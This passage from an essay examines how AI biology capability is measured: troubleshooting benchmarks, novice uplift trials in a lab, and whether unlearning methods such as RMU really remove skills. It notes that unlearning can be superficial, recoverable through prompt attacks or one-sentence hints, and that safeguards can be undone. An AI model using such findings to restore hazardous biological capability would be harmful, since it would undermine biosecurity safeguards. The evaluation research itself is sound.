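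SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists HPCT, MBCT and WCB as non-public tests. The questions are therefore less likely to have been in the models' training data, but outsiders can't easily judge whether answering them requires laboratory experience. Despite this limitation, the results are good evidence that language models have some of the competence that novices lack, at least when someone has already described the problem well.

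### Finding the fault in a protocol

ProtocolQA tests something closer to troubleshooting a failed experiment. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 questions from FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research. Rodriques (2024) argued in *LAB-Bench* that most scientific benchmarks measured knowledge, and that these questions would measure whether a model can do research tasks. For ProtocolQA, the question writers changed or left out a step in published protocols. The test-taker reads the faulty protocol and a description of the disappointing result, then picks the correction from a list.

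OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions so that the test-taker has to write the answer. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54% on this version. In August 2025, every model OpenAI reported on, including o3, scored below both.

o3 scored about twice as high as virologists on one troubleshooting test and lower than laboratory scientists on another in the same year. Supplied answer options explain part of the difference, since they may remind a model of a cause it would not have thought of alone. The tests are also difficult in different ways. VCT questions draw on specialised details from many areas of virology, which gives a widely read model an advantage over any single virologist. The rewritten ProtocolQA contains egregious errors in common protocols,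 which an experienced person may notice quickly. These errors are probably closer to what a novice runs into first.

The 2025 result is out of date, since several newer models are far stronger, but it still shows how much a claim about "expert-level troubleshooting" can depend on the test. Results on other protocol tests support this. BioLP-Bench covers 11 common techniques, and the test-taker has to find the mistake that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. When Meta tested four open-weight models on it, the best, gpt-oss-120b, scored 25%, although the same model scored 47.4% on MBCT, well above the expert reference. BioLP-Bench requires written answers, and a model that flags anything unusual will wrongly flag the harmless changes.

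Another limitation of ProtocolQA is that each question is based on a published protocol, so a model may have already read the right answer. In the ranking by Jia and colleagues, answering such questions is close to recognising common failures with documented fixes. Fewer benchmarks cover the slower skill of adjusting a protocol to local equipment.

BenchBench-Protocol is a troubleshooting benchmark from Benchling, a company that sells software to laboratories. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal says that Benchling's team studied thousands of real experiments and identified the changes scientists had made to get a protocol working. Several experts reviewed the changes, which the team then turned into tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, GPT-5.6 47.1% and the open-weight Kimi K3 45.7%. Typical wrong answers sounded sensible but ignored how experiments behave. For example,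 models treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, or accepted a measurement without considering calibration. Singhal gives no human score, so it is hard to say whether 59% is poor or impressive. He also has a product to promote, though the failures he describes are the ones a bench scientist would expect from someone who had only read about the work.

Some of the advice works on real samples. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes to a protocol for molecular cloning, which copies a piece of DNA inside bacteria, made the protocol 79 times as efficient. This is stronger evidence than any quiz because the result depended on whether cells grew. But the result covers only one protocol, OpenAI was reporting on its own model, and a large gain is easier to find when the starting protocol is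 inefficient.

### Choosing the next experiment

Written questions also don't require the model to interpret messy results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test this skill. In its 100 routine laboratory tasks, an agent (a model that can use tools and work through several steps by itself) interprets raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, while the charts scientists select for papers are usually much cleaner. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

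The most direct test of choosing an experiment is *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from Gamow Labs, a company that works on AI and biological experiments. It is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. Reilly and colleagues built 20 tasks from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each task was set at a point where the laboratory had made a decision. The agent saw only the records that existed at that moment and had to commit to a next step. They graded its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria derived from what the laboratory actually decided.

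GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. Agents met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying something, such as what a measurement showed, but 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound that kills cells had also set off an unusually strong early signal in the NF-κB molecular pathway. Nobody had tested whether the pathway was causing the deaths or was merely active at the same time. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that would have answered this but ranked it second. In another task, the agents had to choose between two ways of preparing DNA for sequencing. All five chose the one with the larger typical fragment size and ignored a broad shoulder on the graph, which indicated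 that much of the DNA was still uncut.

Reilly and colleagues then tested whether the agents lacked the necessary knowledge. They chose five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. For the cell-death task, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. Its score rose from 20% to 75% on the cell-death task and from 23% to 64% on a task about chromosome models. On the sequencing task, it rose only from 35% to 40%, even though the main decision was now correct.

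This fits Ryle's bad chess player, who can recite the right maxim but doesn't think of it when he needs it, since the hint contained no biology. However, the hints are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because whoever wrote them knew the answer, and an agent that has already designed the right experiment needs little more than to be told what to put first. A novice who could write such a hint would hardly need the agent. But the advice about causes and bystanders is general enough for a developer to include in an agent's standing instructions. If that worked across new cases, the weakness would be easy to fix, and safety plans shouldn't count on it lasting.

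The 41% score may misstate how often agents make good decisions in a laboratory, for several reasons. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a solver passed easily, which lowers scores by design. Each agent attempted each task once, and GPT-6 Astra's 95% interval runs from 34% to 48%. The grading treats the laboratory's own decision as correct, although a different next step may have been just as defensible. No agent met 182 of the 406 criteria. The models may share a weakness, or some criteria may have been peculiar to the laboratory. The published results include no human score, so the claim that experts would do better is plausible but untested here. Gamow Labs also offers to produce tasks like these for partners, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that current models need them.

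A benchmark from a company with the opposite interest shows a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* presents MedChemBench, a benchmark of 99 problems from published research in medicinal chemistry. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit. It was best at reconstructing molecular structures and explaining evidence, and did less well at selecting compounds and predicting their numerical properties. The same model scored much lower on LabBench. This may be partly because it could have read some of the published papers used in MedChemBench but is unlikely to have seen the private laboratory records used in LabBench. The two benchmarks also award credit differently, so the exact gap between the scores is not very informative.

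Models' weakness in choosing experiments suggests that they don't yet have all of the skill that matters most when no guide covers the problem, so there is less to remove than their VCT scores imply. But GPT-6 Astra needed only a one-sentence instruction to choose correctly in five hard cases. If a developer weakened a model's ability to choose experiments but left its knowledge in place, a short instruction might restore that ability.

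### Which abilities the tests cover

Interpreting a protocol, diagnosing a failure and synthesising scattered sources are separate abilities, and the evidence on them is very uneven, with diagnosis the best tested. VCT, HPCT, MBCT, ProtocolQA and BenchBench-Protocol all include diagnosis, with hundreds of questions between them and human scores for most. Current models diagnose failures well from a clear written description, but are less reliable when they have to notice the important detail in raw data.

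Researchers have tested protocol interpretation less thoroughly, and usually together with diagnosis. Someone who fails a ProtocolQA question may have misread the procedure, or may have understood it and blamed the wrong step. A test from Meta separates the two somewhat better. Working with outside experts, Meta wrote 60 protocols for low-risk organisms and made 400 multiple-choice questions about the order of steps and about missing steps. Four open-weight models from 2025 scored between 43.6% and 51%, though there is no human score for comparison. The same models scored between 78% and 86% in biology on WMDP, the multiple-choice test by Li and colleagues, which suggests that following a long procedure was not trivial even for models that did well on tests of biological knowledge.

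Existing tests hardly measure synthesis, the ability to combine scattered sources, although this was one of the first worries about language models and biology. FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench* includes tasks on scientific papers, databases and supplementary files, but these mainly test retrieval, since most of the difficulty is in finding one piece of information. Meta describes the benchmark's literature task as needing access to a particular paper, and models did far better once they had a search tool. Synthesis would mean noticing that one paper's temperature and another's cell line can't both be right for the experiment, and working out what to do instead.

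Liu, Ho and colleagues found that most biology benchmarks were narrow and purely knowledge-based, so they collected 750 tasks from experts for *LifeSciBench*. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to reflect work that includes reconciling conflicting results, troubleshooting and deciding what to do next. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*, OpenAI's best model at the time failed 63.9% of the test. But this single score combines synthesis with many other abilities, so it can't show how good models are at synthesis itself.

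In a different kind of test, called ReproBAIT, an agent reproduces a published biological AI tool from scientific papers. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, where a score above 100% means that it beat the published result. The tasks require combining information from several sources, but the product is software, which an agent can run and correct within minutes, whereas someone combining sources for a laboratory procedure may wait days to learn that the combination was wrong.

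None of the question-based tests measures whether a model asks for missing details, which is part of the skill of advising. The description of each failed experiment was written by an expert who knew which details mattered. A novice might report only that "nothing grew", without mentioning that the plates were a month old, and a good adviser would ask about the plates.

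## Whether model skill becomes human skill: trials with novices

A novice may get poor advice from an excellent model if they forget to mention a relevant detail, such as that their plates are old. The most direct way to test how much of a model's skill reaches novices is to give them the model and measure what they achieve. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people in a working laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

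### The Active Site trial

None of the participants had more than two weeks' practice in the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject. They all had four hours of training in how to use language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with language models and the web, and 76 to work with the web alone. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3 and, from August, GPT-5. These models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain the results.

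The five tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials and kept the steps separate. Participants had to measure small volumes with a pipette, keep human cells alive and growing, assemble two plasmids, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. For each task they received a goal but no protocol, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Their only laboratory training was in safety, and they couldn't email an expert or post a question on a forum. They could repeat each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

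Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, which was success in all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people in the model group and five in the web group completed all three.

| Task | Success with models | Success with the web only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% |
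| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

(The percentages for four of the individual tasks are derived from the published ratios and differences.) None of these differences is statistically significant. Part of the gap in virus production may also be because more of the model group succeeded at cell culture, which participants had to do before attempting virus production.

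The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture. The model group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the web group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so a repeat of the trial might well find a smaller effect.

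They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group did better at all except one, finishing the cloning task. They estimated the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The results for each step aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people get started and keep going, even if few finished.

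When Hong and colleagues asked which resources had been helpful, both groups named YouTube most often, ahead of any single model. Videos plausibly help with sterile technique and with judging whether cells look healthy, which are easier to show than to describe. Because the web group also had YouTube, help from its videos doesn't count towards the models' uplift, and changing a language model wouldn't remove it. The model group sent about 23 prompts per person per day, though 40% of the group never sent a model a picture of their work. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the web group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

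### What nine successes can show

A comparison of four people with five is fragile. The ratio of the two success rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the result might have been reported as models helping slightly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this measure alone, the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

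Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting far more successes. Their pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Because so few of the web group succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that models had no effect.

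The difference in success rates, which defines uplift, is more informative here than the ratio. It was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. That is hard to reconcile with the 21.6-point difference in the pilot simulations. It also contradicts the forecasts that Hong and colleagues collected from subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 people in the model group would have finished instead of four.

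One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only some confidence that there was no large effect, which seems about right. The interval includes a rise from 6.6% to 13%, which would roughly double the number of people who succeed.

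Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, which lets each task's results inform the estimates for the others and allows for some people being more able than others. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate is 1.42 times as high with language models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. If 10% of novices would finish a task unaided, about 14% would finish with a language model, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. This estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the five tasks have enough in common to be worth averaging.

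### Where the cloning task went wrong

Molecular cloning was the task where the model group did slightly worse, with 12 successes against 14. Participants first had to decide, from the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA, which pieces would fit together to make each plasmid and which method would join them. This part needed no laboratory skill, but they then had to assemble the plasmids at the bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, checked the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The counts recorded by Hong and colleagues had made a lack of hands-on skill the obvious explanation for most of the failures. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones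 but only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures appeared to have happened at the bench.

The team recounted, going by what each person had used in their last attempt. This changes where the 77 people in the model group seem to have stopped:

| Outcome | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong pieces of DNA | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right pieces but the wrong method | not separated | 4 |
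| Made the right choices but failed afterwards | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original coding, 56 people reached the bench with the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. In the reanalysis, only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. The number of failures that seemed to come from poor manual technique falls from 44 to 17. Another 31 people had made a wrong choice that a good adviser could have corrected before the lab work began.

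The 41% figure may overstate the participants' manual skill. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, people who worked out the right combination were perhaps more careful in general, and the others might have failed at the bench even with it. The figure could also understate that skill, because anyone who found the right combination in the last week had little time left to make it work.

Not every wrong choice was the model's fault. The models of mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice, but they also handled poorly written prompts badly, and a better question might have produced a better answer. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and reagents. The model group submitted its first requests sooner than the web group, but about the same proportion were correct. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could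 enable bioterrorism* that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Bad advice helps explain why the model group did no better than the web group, but not why cloning was so hard, since more than four in five of the web group failed without any advice from a model. SecureBio also has a position in this debate. Mak is an author of both the reanalysis and the essay in which Jia and colleagues argue that inexperience is a weak barrier. But the recount rests on what people wrote in their notebooks and is less open to interpretation than the conclusions drawn from it.

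### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where novices worked on biology problems at a computer rather than in a laboratory. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. They were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as with the web alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain the difference.

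The trial used eight sets of tasks and two groups of people. Ten people without a scientific background answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, including questions from the troubleshooting tests VCT, HPCT and MBCT. They alternated between working with and without models, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with a technical background and programming skills did longer tasks that involved coding. Each usually did one task, either with or without models.

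The multiplier makes the improvement sound larger than it was. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, reports that novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them. The post is a weak source, and its rounded figures imply a ratio closer to 3.4, perhaps because the headline multiplier comes from an adjusted estimate. If the figures are roughly right, models raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and novices who used them still got most answers wrong. This makes the two trials easier to reconcile, because in the laboratory a wrong answer about which pieces of DNA to use was enough to ruin weeks of work.

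Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, probably much less time than the novices had. Hindustan Times reports that novices with models scored 28% on VCT and experts scored 22%.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. o3 had scored 43.8% on VCT by itself, so a novice who copied its answers would probably have beaten the average novice in the trial. Some novices may have relied on weaker models or overruled correct answers that seemed implausible. Zhang and colleagues think the novices used the models badly. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which suggests that ordinary users might fall even further short of what the models can do alone.

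Another reason for caution is that six of the eight sets of tasks depended on the same ten people. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the public test questions online. In one of the design tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave the novices the main scientific paper they needed, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model. But the interval starts at 2.63, so models almost certainly helped with this kind of work.

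In the computer tasks, the correct answer is the finished product, so a novice can submit it without understanding it, whereas in the laboratory the novice still has to carry out the model's advice. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured whether novices can use a model's skill to produce correct answers, while the Active Site trial came closer to measuring whether they acquire any of that skill themselves.

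### Developers' trials and newer models

AI developers also run uplift trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift when it tested how well novices could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. This was one reason Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The finding is more credible because a developer has little to gain from exaggerating the danger of its own product. But the test measured planning on paper, which is closer to the computer-based trial than to laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues also say that earlier uplift studies had only about eight to ten participants, and Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies, including Anthropic's, as either very small or short.

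Trials also go out of date quickly. METR notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, and calls for a trial about every six months. Time is a bigger problem than money. The trial took a team of four more than a year, while a developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

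In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. They tested the models' advice instead, and found that 2026 models handle poor prompts better and no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. For example, a 2026 model recommended the correct pieces of DNA and the correct method for a task that a 2025 model had got wrong on both counts.

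If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right pieces and the right method, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, roughly 25 people would have finished the cloning task instead of 12. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the web group, a difference of about 14 percentage points. This estimate is generous because it assumes that everyone would follow the advice and be as skilled at the bench as the 29 who chose correctly. The METR post gives 15 points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find.

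Current models still make serious mistakes in harder cloning tasks. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can develop a complete protocol. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, passed 27.0% of the tasks. Failed answers typically looked like complete, well-argued plans, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistakes. With ten attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra produced at least one valid plan for 36 of the 50 tasks, but a novice would have to recognise a valid plan among the ten. Some of the failures came from incomplete documentation rather than bad biology, so the pass rate may understate how useful the plans are. The cloning task in the Active Site trial was simpler than real cloning, so a model that is reliable on it could still be unreliable on these tasks.

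A robot may sometimes be able to do the hands-on step. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports three experiments in which a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly every time. The instructions contained errors at first, mostly wrong equipment names, but the model corrected each one after seeing the error message. Three runs of one technique are not much evidence, and most novices don't own a laboratory robot. For someone with access to one, though, a model could handle the step at which 17 people in the cloning task failed by writing instructions for the robot.

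### The competence the novices lacked

The participants in the Active Site trial had a stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy, but 144 of the 153 still didn't complete the core tasks. For premise 2, this is good evidence that a lack of competence is enough to stop most novices for a while. It is weaker evidence that a lack of competence is what stops most would-be misusers, because the trial removed the other obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and so couldn't compare their effects. Participants also had only 156 hours of sessions, or about a month of full-time work, and weren't allowed to study at home, whereas a determined person could take much longer.

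A lack of manual skill seems to have been a smaller part of the problem than many people expected. More than half of the web group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had thought would be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Participants who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at it. Prior experience of biology made no visible difference, but nobody in the trial had much. In cloning, wrong choices stopped more people in the model group than failures at the bench did. The main thing missing was the ability to decide what to do and to notice when a plan was wrong. But cloning may not be typical, and the low success rates in virus production and RNA measurement could have other causes.

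The laboratory results are weaker evidence against premise 4, that models can pass their competence to a user, than they first appear. A model that picks the wrong pieces of DNA has no competence at that step to pass on, so its failure is evidence against premise 3, that models have the competence at all. In cell culture, where participants got usable step-by-step instructions, the models seem to have helped. The computer-based trial supports premise 4 more strongly, but only for tasks that a person can complete by submitting an answer.

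Novices in both trials also had trouble judging a model's advice. An expert can reject a bad suggestion and ask again, while a novice may spend three weeks on it. This difficulty protects against misuse only while models are often wrong. If a model's advice is nearly always right, a novice can follow it without judging it, and will need much less competence than the participants did in 2025.

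## How the removal of a skill would be measured

To find out whether a developer has removed a skill, testers have to compare the model before and after the change. They could do this in a trial with novices, but much of the research on unlearning relies on far cheaper multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. A lower score on those questions does not necessarily mean that the model has lost a skill.

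### WMDP and RMU

The best-known question set is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to make. Academics and consultants wrote the questions after working out what someone would need to know at each stage of an attack, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

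The WMDP questions stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, weapons instructions that it should not have, and specialist knowledge in between. WMDP tests the middle level, which consists of precursors, neighbours and components of the most hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues expected a model with a low score to lack the knowledge needed to help with misuse.

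Most of the biology questions test facts, and Li and colleagues admit that memorised facts may be over-represented there. Some of the cybersecurity questions instead require the model to reason about program code or interpret raw data, so a lower score in that part could reflect a weaker skill.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model reads, each of its layers turns every word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes it on. RMU retrains the model so that, at one chosen layer, text from the forget set produces large, meaningless numbers while text from the retain set produces the same numbers as before. It does this by minimising

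loss = mean over forget text of ‖h′ − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain text of ‖h′ − h‖²

where h is the original model's list of numbers, h′ is the changed model's, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving the rest. Later layers then can't make sense of the forget text. The formula doesn't distinguish facts from skills. It disrupts whatever the model does with text that resembles the forget set, which for biology was a collection of the papers behind the questions.

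The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU for three open-weight models of the time. MMLU is a general test of 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU was a clear advance in 2024. The best of three older methods only reduced Zephyr's biology score to 43.8%, and it also lowered the model's MMLU score by about seven points. Li and colleagues didn't try RMU on chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

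### What a score of 25% can mean

A model's score on a four-option test can fall to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, for very different reasons. Researchers often treat a score near that level as proof that unlearning succeeded. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states this assumption explicitly, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) still treats a lower WMDP score as a sign of stronger unlearning.

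Suppose a PCR produces a blank gel but the control reaction gives a band, and a model is asked what to check next. If the model has lost facts, it may not know what a control reaction contains. If it has lost the skill, it may know this and everything else in the question, but fail to conclude that the machine and reagents are probably fine. It may also have lost neither, but be so badly disrupted by the word "PCR" that it can't give a sensible answer to any question containing it.

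The usual way of scoring multiple-choice tests hides when a model can only write gibberish. Testers often ignore what the model would write and count whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. Such a model therefore still gets a score, close to that of random guessing.

RMU does seem to cause some of this disruption. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that an RMU-treated model gave a valid answer to only about 37% of the WMDP biology questions, and 38.7% of those answers were right. When the testers used letter probabilities instead, the model scored 30.2% overall, with 38.9% on questions where its most probable output was one of the four letters and 25.2% on the rest. The model may also have lost the knowledge, but the overall score can't show that because the model wasn't really answering most of the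 questions.

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) tests for the same problem by replacing one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. The original model generally did slightly better after the swap, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out, but the RMU-treated model's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU. The treated model had answered many of the questions correctly before the swap, so lost knowledge can't explain the drop, and the term itself must have disrupted the model's processing.

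A WMDP score that stays above 25%, the level expected from guessing, is also hard to interpret. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether longer words from the correct WMDP answers appeared anywhere in the forget set. It found matches for 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions and 92.9% of the biology questions, but many of the matches in both fields were coincidences of wording. A developer could therefore remove everything in the forget set and still see a score well above chance, because the model learned some of the answers from other text.

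### Shortcuts in the questions

A test-taker can also score above chance on WMDP with no knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. That is 15 points more than Zephyr scored after RMU, so a treated model that learned to do this would appear to have recovered much of its knowledge.

To find questions that could be guessed from the answer options, O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the four options for each of 1,273 biology questions. The models picked the correct option between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions (31.8%). The researchers removed these and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

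They also built a second version in which the model sees only the question, without the answer options. The testers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusting for length. They dropped 197 questions that made no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, which left 1,076. In this version the model can't benefit from spotting the odd one out, but it still doesn't have to write an answer.

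Some of the 405 "shortcut" questions probably do test knowledge of biology. If only one of four statements about a virus is true, someone who knows the subject can pick it out without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues' scores support this. Their unfiltered model got 73.3% of these questions right, and a model trained without most of the relevant biology text got 49.1%, a gap of 24 points. On the robust questions the gap was under nine points. If the 405 questions tested only tricks, leaving out biology text should hardly have affected the scores on them. The robust set is still the safer test, but it probably misses some real knowledge that the removed questions tested.

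The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training and so were worse at the format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both the filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice examples, after removing any that contained terms on their biology blocklist. Both improved by about two points on the robust questions and the gap remained, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it. Other developers could easily copy this control.

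### Tests in which someone does the task

A performance-based measure avoids many of these problems by requiring the model, or a person it helps, to do the task. The simplest version asks the model for an open answer, which makes guessing nearly useless and gibberish immediately obvious. An agent task also requires the model to choose its own steps, use tools and respond to what happens. A trial such as Active Site's also tests whether a person can turn the model's advice into a result.

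These measures come closer than benchmarks do to the skill that the argument for removal concerns. The models that Hong and colleagues gave to novices scored well on biology benchmarks but hardly changed how many people finished, so lowering a model's benchmark score might make just as little difference.

The drawback of laboratory trials that people mention most is their cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, far more than it cost to create WMDP, which anyone can now rerun for the price of the computing. Unlearning methods need tuning, so they have to be tested many times. Li and colleagues tried RMU at different layers and with three lengths of training, and nobody could afford a new laboratory trial for each combination.

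Noise may be an even bigger problem. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, a score of about 30% has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Suppose 13% of novices completed a set of tasks with the original model, and 6.6% did with the treated one, the same rate as the web-only group in Active Site's trial. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This is about four times as many as Active Site had.

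Safety limits how realistic the task can be. Active Site used a harmless virus because no responsible organisation would ask novices to make a dangerous one. A performance-based measure of a dangerous skill is therefore usually a proxy too, because it replaces the dangerous subject with a safe one. WMDP instead replaces the task with a question. Changing the subject seems better for studying skill, provided that the treated model hasn't merely learned to fail when it sees dangerous words.

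Developers have good reasons to keep realistic tests private, but secrecy makes the reported scores harder for outsiders to check. Li and colleagues complained that private tests covered only a few specific ways of causing harm, so a model could fail all of those tests and still help someone cause harm in another way. Their own test is broader and public, so any researcher can use it to check a claim about unlearning. However, the questions in a public test can end up in the training data of later models.

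It probably makes sense to use proxies while developing a method and performance-based measures before relying on it. A proxy can quickly show that a method doesn't work at all, but it is much less useful for showing that a method has removed the right thing.

### Scoring with and without the facts

A test that is fairly easy to run can distinguish lost facts from lost skill. Testers write problems that require both, then score each model on them twice, once without the necessary facts and once with the facts supplied. Supplying the facts should restore the treated model's score if it has lost only facts, but should help very little if it has lost the skill.

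Suppose the original model solves 60% of a set of troubleshooting problems without the facts and 65% with them, and the treated model solves 30% and 62%. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

drop without the facts = 60 − 30 = 30 points

drop with the facts = 65 − 62 = 3 points

Supplying the facts closed 27 points of the 30-point gap, so nearly all of what the model lost was facts. A user who can look them up would have a model almost as capable as the original. If the developer had tested only on WMDP, they might have seen the drop in score and called the removal a success.

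The pattern would be different if the model had lost the skill. If the treated model scored 30% without the facts and 34% with them, it would be 30 and 31 points below the original model. Even when given the same information as the original, it would be unable to use it. A developer who wants to remove a skill should hope for this result.

A disturbed model can produce the same two scores. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on facts about fictional authors, asking each question with and without a passage that contained the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, models treated with RMU scored below 0.05 even when given the passage. One of them answered a question about a Kuwaiti writer by repeating the syllable "den". With the passage, answering required only reading, which the model could still do on other subjects, so the low score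 wasn't evidence of a lost skill.

The test therefore needs a third condition, in which the text supplies the answer itself and the model only has to repeat it. The invented scores then look like this:

| Model | Problem alone | With the facts | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
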